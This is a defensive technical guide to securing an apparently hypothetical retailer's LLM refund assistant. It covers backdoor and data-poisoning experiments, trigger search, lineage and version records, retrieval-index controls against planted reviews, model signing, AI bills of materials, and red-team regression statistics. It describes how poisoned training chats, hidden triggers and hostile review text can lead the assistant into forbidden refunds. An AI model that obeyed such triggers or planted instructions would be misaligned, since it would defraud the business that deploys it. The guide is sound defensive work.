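The effect also appeared in a test that used bird names instead of number lists. In the training data, 600 requests for bird names were answered with names that went out of use long ago. After training on these alone, one model wrote like someone from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to prompts mentioning Michael. The figure rose to 71.9% when the researchers added 20,000 requests answered with modern bird names.

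The retailer's own daytime chats could provide this contrast with the contractor's evening chats, so the trial has to use the same mixture of data as the real training run. For comparison, the retailer can train another copy of the model with the same settings but without the new batch.

These results also cast doubt on the suggestion by the NSA, CISA and the FBI to add enough clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This should weaken an attack like Draganov and colleagues', which depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. But it does little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, and it strengthened the one in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, so the retailer shouldn't rely on it.

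#### Finding the trigger in the data

Testers are very unlikely to guess a trigger, but it is somewhere in the training data, which the retailer has. A program can list the names, codes and phrases that are more common in the new batch than in earlier ones. The testers then add each one to requests for forbidden refunds.

If a backdoor works 30% of the time, ten requests with the right trigger have a 97% chance of revealing it. Testing 200 candidate triggers would take 2,000 requests. The candidates won't include a trigger that depends on writing style or on two conditions together, so passing this test doesn't prove that the batch is clean.

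For the base model, the retailer has the weights but not the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for recovering triggers in that situation, and compares four ways of getting a model to reveal a backdoor. Draganov and colleagues also audited finished models, partly by asking them about their favourite things. The audits sometimes detected the attack, but did worse when the planted preference appeared only after a password.

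Monitoring after release has the same weakness. The agencies say that slow changes in a system's behaviour are more likely to be drift and abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack, but a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses the trigger.

### Finding every model that used a bad batch

In December, an employee discovers that the September batch contained 30 poisoned chats. The retailer now has to find out which models were trained on them, which it can do only if it kept three kinds of record.

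The retailer first needs an immutable snapshot, a saved copy of the dataset that nobody can change. Anyone who corrects the data creates a new snapshot. The retailer also needs a record of the differences between snapshots, such as "added 2,962 transcripts, removed 12". Finally, it needs lineage, which links each model to the data and the earlier model it was built from.

lakeFS, an open-source tool, provides snapshots for files in cloud storage. It works much like Git, the program that developers use to track changes to code. A team saves a version of the data as a "commit" and can later retrieve the files as they were at that point. It can also create a branch, a separate line of versions for changes that other users don't see. According to lakeFS, branches don't copy the files, so they take up little extra space. In November 2025, lakeFS (2025) announced that it had acquired DVC, another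 widely used tool for the same job.

The retailer could put each new batch in its own branch and let training programs read only the main branch. After the second approval, someone merges the batch into it and records the commit in the provenance log. Each training run saves the commit, the starting model and the settings alongside the new model.

These could be the records in December:

| Model | Started from | Trained on | Affected? |
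|---|---|---|---|
| September assistant | August assistant | August batch | No |
| October assistant | September assistant | September batch | Yes, directly |
| November assistant | October assistant | October batch | Yes, through the October assistant |
| Input filter, version 4 | Separate base model | July to September batches | Yes, directly |

A search for models trained on the September batch would find the October assistant and the input filter, but it would miss the November assistant, which customers are using. The team also has to trace which models were built from affected ones. It should check whether anyone used an affected model to generate synthetic training data, because that data may carry the problem into other models.

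The retailer can go back to the September assistant while it repairs the later ones. It makes a new snapshot without the 30 chats, retrains the October assistant starting from the September assistant, and then retrains the November assistant starting from the new October one. It retrains the input filter separately. Training the existing November assistant on more clean chats would be quicker, but a backdoor can survive a lot of further training. Before release, the testers try the product code on every new model.

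If the team isn't sure it has found all the poisoned chats, it should leave out the whole batch, or everything from the dishonest employee. Losing 3,000 transcripts is usually better than retraining twice.

Keeping every snapshot can conflict with privacy, since a customer may ask the retailer to delete a chat. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept that organisations sometimes need to delete old material from an append-only database. One solution is to keep only hashes in the log and store the chats elsewhere. The retailer can then delete a chat and log the deletion, but it can no longer rebuild the exact dataset that an old model was trained on.

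### Protecting a retrieval index

The agencies' guidance covers data used to train and operate AI systems, but its advice on poisoning is mainly about training. A retrieval index needs its own controls because a new document can affect customers within minutes, without a training run in between when it could be stopped. The controls below are based on how the attacks work.

#### Write permissions

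The retailer should decide separately for each source who may add text and what the assistant may use it for.

| Source | Who can add text | Review | What the assistant may use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return and refund policies | One of two named employees, with the other's approval | A person reads every change | Questions about the rules |
| Product manuals | The purchasing team | Automatic scan, and a person reads a sample | Questions about the product |
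| Customer reviews | Customers who bought the product | Automatic scan, and a person reads anything flagged | Customers' opinions of the product |

The account that runs the search should have read-only access to the index. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the assistant could use it to plant documents. The retailer can also hash each approved document and compare the index with the list of hashes every night to find text added without approval.

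#### Source labels

Each passage in the index should have a label with its source, author, approval date and document version. The indexing program has to set the source label based on where the document came from, because any customer can write "official returns policy" at the top of a review.

The application should enforce the labels. For a question about returns, it can search only the policies, so a false return period in a review never reaches the model. If a conversation includes a passage from a review, the application can require a clerk's approval for any refund. Instructing the model not to rely on reviews is a weaker control, because text in a hostile review may override the instruction.

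For data from the open web, the NSA, CISA and the FBI suggest trusting information only if many websites agree on it. This doesn't suit the retailer's policies, which have one correct source. It also doesn't work well for reviews, because an attacker can easily write ten that agree with each other.

#### Review of new documents

To catch false facts, which a scan for hidden instructions would miss, the retailer can keep a list of 100 common questions with approved answers. Before publishing a document, it adds the document to a test copy of the index and asks the application all 100 questions. If the answer about return periods changes from 30 days to 90, someone has to confirm that the policy changed.

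#### Rollback

If a bad document gets through, the retailer needs to remove it quickly. An index usually stores a document as many short passages, each with a list of numbers that the search uses to compare meanings. Deleting the original article may leave these passages behind. If every passage is labeled with the document's version, the team can delete them all at once. It also has to clear any saved answers that the application reuses.

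The alternative is to restore the whole index from an earlier snapshot. This is the better choice if nobody knows which documents are bad, but it undoes every legitimate change made since the snapshot. Restoring yesterday's index could remove a product recall notice that staff published this morning, so someone has to review the differences between the two versions and put such documents back.

The team then searches its logs for conversations in which the assistant retrieved the bad passages and checks the refunds that followed. It should also keep those conversations out of the fine-tuning data. If the assistant told 200 customers that they had 90 days to return their purchases, next month's model could learn the false rule from those chats, even though the document is gone.

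## What must be recorded to identify a version of an LLM application?

Developers usually identify a version of ordinary software by its Git commit, but that isn't enough for the refund assistant. (The retailer's details in this section are invented.)

Suppose the assistant refuses a forbidden refund on Monday 5 October and grants the same request a week later. The application runs the same commit on both days. But between those days, the retailer loaded a newly trained model from storage, a manager reworded the system prompt on an admin page, staff added 40 documents to the index, and an engineer made the input filter less strict because it was blocking honest customers. Any of these changes could explain the refund.

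Booth and colleagues explain that developers can track the code defining a model's architecture with ordinary tools, but training and fine-tuning, which produce the weights, are harder to track in full. They advise organisations to document whatever their secure development practices don't cover, which at the retailer would include most of what determines whether a customer gets a refund.

### The version record

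A version record is the list that identifies every component of one release. This could be the record for the assistant that the retailer released on 12 October:

| Component | Entry for release 2026-10.2 |
|---|---|
| Application code | Commit 7be1… |
| Base model | Developer's name and version, hash of all the files 4d90… |
| Adapter | October assistant, hash e27c…, trained from the September assistant |
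| Training data | September batch, hash 51ab… |
| System prompt | Version 37, hash 08fd… |
| Chat template | Hash b3a6… |
| Tools | Refund tool definition, version 6; refunds up to €20 without a clerk; read-only access to orders |
| Index | Snapshot of 12 October, embedding model version 2, five passages per question |
| Input filter | Version 4, hash 6e11…, blocks messages that score above 0.8 |
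| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3, no more than 600 tokens per answer, no fixed seed |
| Serving software | Name and version, 16-bit weights, processor type |
| Tests | Suite version 12, grader version 3, passed on 11 October |
| Approval | Head of payments, 12 October |

Some of these entries are easy to forget. The chat template joins the system prompt, the passages and the customer's messages into one text. If a new template marks the end of the system prompt differently, the model may treat the refund rules differently. The model reads the description in the tool definition to decide when to call the tool, so rewording that description can change how often the model tries to issue refunds. The tool's permissions are usually set in the payment system, where the assistant's developers may not notice a change.

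The embedding model turns each passage into the numbers that the search compares. Replacing it can change which passages the search finds for a question, even if no document has changed. The serving software, which runs the model, may also store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. This is called quantisation, and it produces a slightly different model.

The retailer doesn't need the training data to run the assistant, but its hash connects the release to the chats the model learned from.

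#### Keeping the record accurate

Someone who types in the record by hand may be mistaken about what is running. It would be better for the release program to compute the hashes from the files it loads, and to start only if they match the approved record. The retailer can then save the record as a file in its code repository. The commit that contains this file identifies the whole release, provided nobody can change a component without changing the file.

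Staff add documents to the index every day, so making a new release for each document would be impractical. Instead, the version record can fix the search settings and permitted sources, and the production log can include the index snapshot used in each conversation.

A hash can identify a file but can't recreate it, so the retailer also has to keep the files. Retraining can't reliably reproduce a lost model, even with the same data and settings, because some training calculations add numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish. Booth and colleagues recommend archiving documentation of the training process, the versions of the tools that prepared the data, and the reasons for choosing the model. They rate archiving as a low priority compared with other tasks, but it deserves a higher priority for a team that wants to rerun an old release against a new attack.

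### Prompt versioning and approval

The simplest way to version a prompt is to store it as a file beside the code. Someone proposes an edit, a colleague reviews the changed lines, and the automated tests run. The new wording goes live with the next release, and the commit identifies both the prompt and the code.

A prompt registry is a database that holds prompts outside the code. Langfuse, an open-source tool, includes one. Each time someone edits a prompt, Langfuse saves the new text under a new version number and leaves the earlier text unchanged. A label is a name that points to one of these numbers. The application normally fetches the version labelled "production", so a manager can release a new version without redeploying the application. To release version 38, the manager moves the label from version 37 to version 38, and can undo the change by moving it back.

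This is convenient for a support manager who knows the refund rules but doesn't write code. But it also lets the assistant change within a minute or so, without a new commit or a test. Langfuse lets administrators protect a label so that ordinary members can write drafts but can't put them into production. That controls who may release a prompt, but the retailer still has to make sure someone has tested it.

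A label such as "production" is also a poor record of which prompt was used, because it can later be moved to another version. The record needs to include the version number, and preferably a hash of the text. Langfuse's software also keeps a local copy of the prompt, by default for about a minute, to avoid fetching it for every request. Just after someone moves the label, one server may therefore be using version 38 while another is still using version 37.

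| | Files in the code repository | Prompt registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who can edit easily | Developers | Anyone with access, including support managers |
| Release | With the code, after the same tests | Immediately, when someone moves the label |
| Undoing a change | Usually another release | Moving the label back |
| Main risk | Slow changes, so people look for a way round the process | A prompt goes live without passing the release gate |

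The repository is the better choice for the refund assistant, because the assistant has one important prompt and a careless edit could cost money. A company with 50 prompts and many non-technical editors might prefer a registry. It could get most of the repository's protection by having the application load a fixed prompt version, such as 37, and changing that version number only through the release gate.

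In either case, someone other than the author should also approve each change. The head of payments could approve wording about refunds, and a developer could approve the rest. The approver should see the old and new texts side by side, along with the test results, because adding one word, such as "usually", can turn a refund rule into a suggestion.

Prompt templates often contain placeholders that the application fills in for each conversation with values such as today's date or the customer's name. The hash of the template doesn't cover those values, so the log has to record them.

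### Hosted models and redirected names

If the retailer switched to a hosted model, the record would contain little more than the model's name in place of the entries for model files and serving software. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of a model that often has a date in its name. Others are aliases, which the host can redirect to a newer snapshot. For example, OpenAI's alias "gpt-4o" pointed to a May 2024 snapshot until October 2024, when OpenAI redirected it to one from August. An application that requested "gpt-4o" then got a different model even if nothing in the application had changed.

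An alias saves work and may bring improvements, but for an assistant that pays out money, the retailer should request a snapshot by name. The retailer should treat a switch to another snapshot as a change of base model and do the red teaming that such a change requires.

Hosts don't keep snapshots available forever. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of models they plan to retire, with dates. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Ofcom's example of a first red-teaming exercise takes 38 working days, which would leave about a week of those 60 days for fixes. The retailer should put the retirement date in the version record as soon as the host announces it and, if possible, start testing a replacement before the notice arrives.

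Even with a fixed snapshot, the customer can't see the host's processors or serving software, or prove which model produced an answer, so it has to rely on what the host reports. Sharif proposes signing each output to tie it to a model version, and claims that no production system does this yet. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and Sharif has a reason to stress the gap.

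The retailer can still record the model name it requested, the name returned with the answer, the time, and any code the host returns to identify its configuration. The nightly regression tests may show that the model's behaviour has changed, but not what the host did.

### Model signing

If the retailer runs its own model, it can check the files with a digital signature, much as it checks a batch of transcripts. Models are harder to sign because they consist of many files, some very large. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one list that covers all the files, because separate signatures are harder to check and allow the files to become mismatched.

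*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's specification for signing models. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes, and signs the list. The list can include hashes of configuration files and datasets as well as weights. The program stores the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change. A verifying program checks the signature and every hash on the list.

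CoSAI also suggests combining the file hashes into one root hash, which is what the version record above gives for the base model.

#### How Sigstore replaces long-lived keys

A signature is only as trustworthy as the private key behind it, and a company that keeps the same key for years may eventually leak it. Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process for a training pipeline:

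1. The pipeline proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority through a login service.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and lasts only long enough to sign one model.
3. The pipeline signs the model, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log.
4. Anyone who later receives the model can check the signature, the identity and the log entry, even though the certificate has expired.

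The log also helps the company notice if an insider signs a rogue model in its name, as long as somebody watches it. But a public log reveals who signed something and when. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) drew on interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners and found that privacy concerns, integration problems and organisational factors held back the use of Sigstore. The study concerned ordinary software, but a retailer would probably meet the same obstacles. The OpenSSF specification also supports private Sigstore installations and ordinary keys, so the retailer doesn't have to publish anything.

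#### When to sign and what to claim

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training, because someone inside the company could alter it before publication. It also recommends checking the signature after download and again just before loading the model. In the retailer's case, the training program would add the first signature, and the server that runs the assistant would do the last check.

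A signature can cover claims about a model as well as its files. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this hash"), provenance ("this process made the model from these inputs") and other properties, such as a test score. The retailer's training program could sign a statement that it trained the October adapter from the September assistant on data with the hash 51ab…. If that statement proved false, the retailer would know which signer's later claims to distrust.

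#### Who signs models

The best-documented user is NVIDIA, which helped write the specification. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has since March 2025 signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. In the description of its security process, however, NVIDIA says only that signing has started and that complete coverage is an eventual goal. The two statements may date from different times or cover different models.

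NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so the signature protects customers against later tampering but not against changes made between training and signing. For example, NVIDIA's signature on the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in its catalogue authenticates what NVIDIA published, but not Meta's training.

HiddenLayer, a security company that also worked on the specification, says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it. Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "Alpha" and was still the latest version in May 2026. Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations that helped create the specification, and none of it shows how many customers check the signatures.

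If the retailer's base model has no signature, the retailer can compare the download with any hashes the developer publishes, then sign its own copy so that it can detect later changes.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that its users can check whether they depend on a vulnerable one. A bill of materials for AI also lists models and datasets. It is mainly for people outside the team, such as customers and auditors, whereas the retailer keeps the version record for its own staff.

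The two dominant formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. The standards body Ecma International has adopted CycloneDX 1.7 as a standard that covers machine-learning models as well as software and hardware. An example from CycloneDX describes version 2.0 of a text-to-speech model, lists version 0.9.0 of another model as its ancestor, and links to documentation for both. The format can also include a model card, which summarizes a model's training, performance, intended uses and limitations. The retailer could use the ancestor field to record that the October assistant came from the September one.

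SPDX 3 has separate sections for AI models and datasets. The model section has fields for training information, settings, limitations, energy use and safety risks. The dataset section covers the data's origin, preparation and known biases, and whether it contains sensitive personal information. The choice between formats may not matter much in practice, since some products can write both. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes one that exports the same record as CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0.

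The retailer could list its system prompt as a file with a hash in either format, but a bill of materials can be valid without including the prompt, the temperature or the filter's threshold, so it may not be a complete version record. It is easier to write the full version record first and generate the bill of materials from it.

#### Government guidance

In May 2026, the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials. They fall into seven groups, as listed by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026): the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security, and performance indicators. The elements include hashes, the models that a model was built from, and the origin and sensitivity of the data. According to *AIBOM Fields Explained*, a blog post by the software company Redwerk, the models group has 13 elements. Redwerk considers the hash the most important,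 because without it a recipient can't test whether the other entries describe the model they received.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) to change as AI develops. OWASP published a guide to CycloneDX's AI features in March 2026. Teams therefore have plenty of recent advice, but these publications don't show whether anyone follows it.

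#### How complete the records are

In the largest recent study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool collects whatever information it can find about each model and writes a CycloneDX file. The files scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. The study measured how much information developers make available, which is only indirect evidence of adoption.

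That average overstates how complete the files are, because every file got full marks for required fields such as a serial number, which the tool can fill in automatically. The average for model-card information was below 20%. About 73% of the files named a licence, but only 39% named a dataset and 25% gave the training settings. A retailer that downloads a typical model would therefore not learn from its file what the developer trained it on. Some entries may be missing because the tool overlooked information in an unusual place.

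Writing the record during training would avoid much of this. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a tool that creates and signs such a record, which includes hashes of the data and details of the training environment. It can't do this for a base model that someone else has already trained.

### Why identical records can give different answers

Two servers running the same release can answer the same message differently. The usual reason is sampling, in which the serving software picks each token partly at random. But answers often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token.

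*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. Researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one large open-weight model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

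Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store each number in a model with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 0.1 away. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines attributes the varying order of additions to changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. To work efficiently, the software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches. The rounding then differs slightly, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Everything after that token can differ too. Many people had assumed that the order varies because a processor's cores finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines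 argues that this rarely matters when a model is producing text, since the calculations normally use a fixed order for a given set of requests.

The answer a customer receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Customers cannot see or control the size of the batch, although no information passes between them.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the researchers had made little effort to speed up the fix. The fix doesn't guarantee the same results on a different processor or software version, so both belong in the version record.

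#### Replaying an attack

Suppose the log shows that the assistant paid a forbidden refund on a busy Saturday. A developer replays the conversation on the same release at temperature zero, and the assistant refuses. The replay doesn't rule out a fault in the release, because refusing and calling the refund tool may have been almost equally probable, and Saturday's larger batch may have changed the outcome.

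The developer should replay the attack at the temperature used in the live application, with other requests running alongside it, and report how often it succeeds. If a test server handles one message at a time at temperature zero, it should give the same answer every time, so the developer may learn no more from 200 repeats than from one. The usual upper bound on the success rate wouldn't apply to these repeats, because they aren't independent.

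Software with Thinking Machines' fix makes it easier to find out why an answer changed. If the developer changes only the prompt and the answer changes, the batch can't be the cause. But repeatable answers aren't safer, since an attack that works once on such a system should work again whenever the rest of the input is the same.

A replay can also differ from the original conversation because the tools return different data. The assistant looks up orders, and an order that was 29 days old during the attack may be 35 days old during the replay. To replay a conversation, a retailer needs the data that the tools returned at the time as well as the customer's words.

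### What the production log must hold

A production log records what happened in each conversation. To connect it to the version record for a release, the application has to write the release number into the log as it handles each request. Working out the version later from the timestamp is unreliable, because a new release may reach some servers several minutes before others.

The log also holds customers' complaints, addresses and purchases. European data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and often gives people the right to have it deleted. But investigators would like to keep everything, because a backdoor or a planted document may go unnoticed for months. The retailer can reduce this conflict by keeping technical details longer than the conversation.

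| What the log holds | What it is for | How long the retailer keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Release number, prompt version, index snapshot | Finding the version record | Two years |
| Identifiers and versions of the retrieved passages | Finding every conversation that used a planted document | Two years |
| Filter's decision, and the type and result of each tool call | Showing which controls failed | Two years |
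| Random conversation number and time | Connecting the entries | Two years |
| Sampling settings and seed, server, number of requests in the batch if available | Replaying the conversation | 60 days |
| Customer's messages, assistant's answers, data returned by tools | Replaying the conversation | 60 days, or until an investigation ends |

For a hosted model, the log must also include the model name the host returned and the host's request ID, so that the host can look for its own record of the request.

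The log doesn't need a copy of every retrieved passage if it records each passage's version and the retailer keeps old versions. The long-term part of the log shouldn't contain real order numbers. The retailer can replace each one with a random number and keep the key that links the two in a separate store that few people can open. As long as the key exists, someone could use it to trace the entries to a customer, so they remain personal data and need protection. Deleting the key along with the conversation makes tracing much harder, although an exact time and an unusual purchase may still identify someone.

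If the retailer discovers on day 90 that a review was triggering refunds, it can find every affected conversation and the release that handled it, but it can no longer read or replay the conversations because the text has been deleted. It could keep the text of conversations that led to a refund for longer than the rest, since those are the most likely to matter in a fraud case. That would be easier to justify than keeping routine conversations, such as questions about opening hours, for two years.

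Deleting a conversation from the log also doesn't remove it from a model that was trained on it. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking which models were trained on sensitive data and considering whether to restrict those models to people who have access to that data. The retailer can't apply that restriction to an assistant that serves the public, so it has to remove personal details from the chats before training.

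## How is a security regression traced to the change that caused it?

The retailer is preparing a release for 26 October with 16 changes since the 12 October release, including a newly trained model and a system prompt that now tells the assistant to be flexible with loyal customers. The team runs each of 40 attack prompts ten times on each version, and successful attacks rise from 12 of 400 to 28 of 400. (The retailer's figures in this section are invented.) The version record lists every difference between the two releases, but the team still has to work out whether the new release is really less secure and, if so, which difference is responsible.

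### Is the new version really worse?

The attack success rate rose from 3% to 7%. A common way to compare two rates is to divide the difference by its standard error, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance:

z = (0.07 − 0.03) ÷ √(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 2.6

The success rate across all 800 runs is 0.05. If the two versions were equally secure, a gap this large would appear just under 1% of the time, so the gap looks like strong evidence of a regression.

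But the calculation treats all the runs as independent, and ten runs of the same prompt aren't. A prompt that succeeds against the assistant once is more likely to succeed again. If each prompt gave the same result every time, 400 runs would contain no more information than 40.

Comparing the versions prompt by prompt is safer. Suppose 7 prompts succeeded more often on the new version, 1 succeeded less often, and 32 didn't change. The sign test ignores the 32 and treats the other eight as coin tosses, as if the versions were equally secure. The p-value is the chance that eight tosses would split at least as unevenly as 7 to 1, which is 2 × (1 + 8) ÷ 2⁸, or about 0.07.

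The sign test also ignores the size of each change. Suppose the eight prompts changed by +5, +4, +3, +2, +1, +1, +1 and −1 successes, for a total of 16 extra successes. A permutation test tries all 256 ways of giving these changes a plus or minus sign. Ten of them produce a total at least as far from zero as 16, so the p-value is about 0.04. Two reasonable tests therefore give p-values on either side of the usual 5% threshold, and a team that picks its test after seeing the data can pick the one that gives the result it wants.

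A p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the new version is safe. When only eight prompts change, the sign test has little power to detect a regression, and with five or fewer it can't reach significance at the 5% level. Since the assistant pays out money, the team should hold the release, collect more evidence and read the seven prompts that got worse. If five of them claim that the customer has shopped there for years, the reworded prompt is an obvious suspect.

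A reliable new attack on refunds should block the release without further statistics, whatever happens to the average. A thief needs only one attack that works, but the sign test would count an attack that went from 0 successes in ten tries to 10 in ten as just one prompt that got worse.

#### More prompts or more repeats?

The uncertainty in the average change has two sources. Prompts differ in how much the new version affects them, and each run adds noise of its own. If the team runs n prompts m times on each version, then:

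standard error = √((b² + w²/m) ÷ n)

In this formula, b measures how much the true change varies from prompt to prompt, and w is the noise from running a prompt once on each version. The next table uses b = 0.10 and w = 0.31.

| Prompts | Runs of each prompt per version | Total runs per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.2 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 1.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.6 points |
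| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.7 points |

Running 400 prompts once each gives about as precise an answer as running 40 prompts 100 times each, with a tenth as many runs. Repeats reduce only the noise from individual runs, while extra prompts also reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between prompts. This holds only if the prompts are different attacks, since 400 rewordings of one message would behave more like a single prompt.

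The team could therefore decide which statistical test to use and what result would block the release, then write 200 new prompts and run each one twice on both versions. It shouldn't keep adding runs until the p-value drops below 5%, because chance alone will eventually produce that. It also shouldn't just rerun the seven prompts that got worse, because some of them probably got worse by luck and would tend to improve the second time.

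Suppose 24 of the new prompts get worse and 7 improve. The sign test now gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is good evidence of a regression, even though the share of changed prompts that got worse is lower than before (77% instead of 88%).

#### Keeping the comparison fair

Both versions need to be tested under the same conditions, or the team may mistake a change in the test for a change in the application. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes this problem in its earlier releases, where choices in the method could affect the results and make it hard to tell whether a system's robustness had changed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (2026) recommends using identical decoding settings (such as temperature) for every model and reporting intervals and the grader's error rate for each one. Its graders also agreed with each other less often when more attacks succeeded,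 so the retailer's grader could be less reliable on the version that appears to have got worse.

It also helps to run the old version twice on the same prompts and compare the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions and found that 27% of the answers changed between versions. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers changed, so the difference between versions was much larger than the variation between runs. If two runs of the retailer's old version differed as often as the old and new versions did, there would be no regression to trace.

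### Bisection

Once the team has confirmed the regression, it needs an attack that succeeds much more often on the new version than on the old one. It picks a message in which a customer who claims to be loyal asks for a refund on day 45, although the return period is 30 days. The message leads to a forbidden refund call in about 1% of attempts on the old version and 30% on the new one. Repeating one prompt is appropriate here because the team is looking for the change that made this attack work, not measuring the assistant's overall security.

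Bisection finds the change that caused the regression by repeatedly halving the list of candidates. The team lists the 16 changes in the order developers made them, builds the version from just after the eighth, and tries the attack. If the attack often works, the cause is among the first eight changes, and if it rarely works, the cause is among the last eight.

| Version tested | Result of the attack | Remaining suspects |
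|---|---|---|
| After change 8 | Rarely works | Changes 9 to 16 |
| After change 12 | Often works | Changes 9 to 12 |
| After change 10 | Rarely works | Changes 11 and 12 |
| After change 11 | Often works | Change 11 |

Bisection takes four tests to search 16 changes and ten to search 1,000. But one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the list, and the later tests never return to the right half. If each test is right 95% of the time, all four are right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so nearly one search in five would end at the wrong change.

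Repeating the attack makes each test more reliable. Suppose the team makes 20 attempts on each version and calls the version bad if at least two succeed. If the attack succeeds 1% of the time on good versions and 30% of the time on bad ones, this rule misjudges about 1.7% of good versions and 0.8% of bad ones. The chance of four correct results rises to about 95%. The team should still check the result by making fresh attempts on the versions just before and just after the suspected change, with more attempts per version than in the search.

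Bisection also assumes that a fault, once introduced, remains in every later version. If change 5 lets the attack in, change 7 blocks it and change 11 lets it in again, the search in the table would find change 11 and miss change 5. The team must also be able to rebuild each intermediate version, including its model, prompts and index. If several changes went in together and nobody kept the versions in between, bisection can identify only the group.

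### Swapping components between releases

Bisection identifies the change that made the fault appear, though an earlier change may also have been necessary. In this case it identified change 11, the new model, but the fault may also depend on change 4, the reworded prompt. A team that overlooks this might conclude that this month's training data is at fault and start searching for poisoned chats.

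To check, the team runs the attack on all four combinations of the two models and the two prompts, 200 times each, and counts the forbidden refund calls:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 (1%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| New model | 2 (1%) | 60 (30%) |

The new model and the new prompt are each safe with the old version of the other, but dangerous together. If the effects of the two changes added up, the attack would work in about 1.5% of attempts, not 30%. Statisticians call this an interaction. A plausible explanation is that the old model mostly ignored the sentence about loyal customers and the new model acts on it. If the team had changed the model first and the prompt second, bisection would have identified the prompt change as the cause.

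Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they kept the prompt fixed and changed the model in a question-answering agent from LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM applications. With GPT-4, the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while with GPT-3.5 it fell by almost nine percentage points. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but gave it in a format that the agent's software couldn't read. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore work badly with the next.

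If a release changes five components, there are 32 combinations of old and new, which is usually too many to test. The team can start with ten:

- Put each new component, one at a time, into the old release.
- Put each old component, one at a time, into the new release.

If one component caused the regression, adding it to the old release will make the attack work, and removing it from the new release will stop it. If the regression comes from an interaction between the new model and the new prompt, as in the retailer's case, adding just one of them to the old release won't make the attack work, but removing either from the new release will stop it. Some components have to be changed together, such as an embedding model and the index built with it, because the index won't work with a different model.

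Teams can use the same method inside a component. If the new prompt differs from the old one in six sentences, the team can restore the old sentences one at a time and see when the attack stops working. Researchers call this kind of test an ablation.

### Changes that the team didn't make

Sometimes an attack starts to work on an application that nobody at the company has changed, perhaps because the host has updated its model. The retailer can detect such changes by keeping one old release frozen and including it in the nightly tests. If the current release gets worse and the frozen one doesn't, the cause is probably among the team's own changes. If both get worse on the same night, the team should look for something both releases share, such as the host, the grader or a service that the tools call.

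The grader is the easiest cause to rule out, because the team can grade last month's saved answers again. If more of those answers are now graded as successful attacks, the grader has changed and the assistant may be fine.

With a hosted model, the retailer can't freeze everything, but it can send the same attacks to a dated snapshot and to the alias that normally points to it. If only the alias's results change, the host has probably redirected it to another model. If the snapshot's results change too, the host may have altered its filters or serving software. The retailer would have to send the host the request IDs and ask it to confirm this.

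Even an improved model can break the software around it. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, and the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around the code, so a program that expected plain code would have failed far more often. When the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June answers passed the tests, compared with 52% for March. A similar change in formatting could become a security problem for the retailer if a filter recognises refund calls by their format.

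### What studies have found about safety shifts

#### After fine-tuning on harmless data

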